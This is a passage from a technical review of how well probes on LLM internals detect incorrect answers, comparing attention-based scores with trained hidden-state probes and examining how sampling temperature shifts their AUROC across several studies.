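One attention-based score needs no training. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, measure how widely each part of the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens. The measure is 1 − Σp², where p are the attention weights. It is zero when all the attention goes to one token and 0.75 when it is evenly divided among four. Averaged over the whole model, the score had an AUROC of 0.736, compared with 0.739 for a trained hidden-state probe moved to new domains, so training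 added almost nothing after the shift. But three of the five models were from the Qwen3 family, where the score did best, and plain token entropy beat it on Llama-3.1-8B.

### Changing how the model generates the answer

A probe still depends on the decoding settings used to produce the answer it reads. The hidden state just before the first answer token is the same whichever token the software then samples. If the model gives Canberra a probability of 67% and Sydney 24%, a probe that reads only this state gives both answers the same score. A probe that reads later tokens can distinguish them, but if it was trained on greedy answers, its training data may include few cases in which the model gave a fairly high probability to one answer and wrote another.

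*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) identifies this mismatch as the main risk of random sampling for two detectors that compare hidden states with the model's top token. Both still performed well on sampled answers.

Ostmeier and colleagues tested the change directly by training a detector on nearly greedy answers and applying it to answers sampled at temperature 1. Its performance was stable on TriviaQA and HotpotQA but dropped sharply on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, possibly because a single unlucky draw can change the chosen option without changing much else in the detector's input.

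A second medical study, Liu (2026), *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, also found a drop in AUROC. Liu trained a correctness probe on answers sampled at temperature 0.8. Its AUROC was 0.716 on held-out answers from the same collection and 0.610 on a separate test set with answers generated at temperature 0.1. Liu attributes the drop mainly to temperature, but the questions also changed. Liu also chose the probe's layer by AUROC on held-out answers, which could have slightly inflated the 0.716. On the separate test set, the probe still had a higher AUROC than all five single-answer scores in the comparison. Agreement among ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.804 in the same study.

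Binkowski and colleagues generated answers at temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0 but trained a separate probe for each. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, AUROC was higher at 1.0 on five of six datasets. For the 3-billion-parameter version, AUROC on Natural Questions fell from 0.779 at 0.1 to 0.693 at 1.0. The models' errors also changed with temperature, as in Cacioli's sweep, so a higher AUROC does not necessarily mean a better detector.

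Testing each of those probes on answers to the same questions sampled at the other temperature would isolate the effect of temperature, which Liu's experiment mixes with the effect of changing the questions. Repeating the test on a second dataset would show whether the two losses add up. Until someone does this, an operator who changes the temperature of delivered answers has good reason to check the probe on newly labelled answers, and to retrain it if its ranking has got worse.
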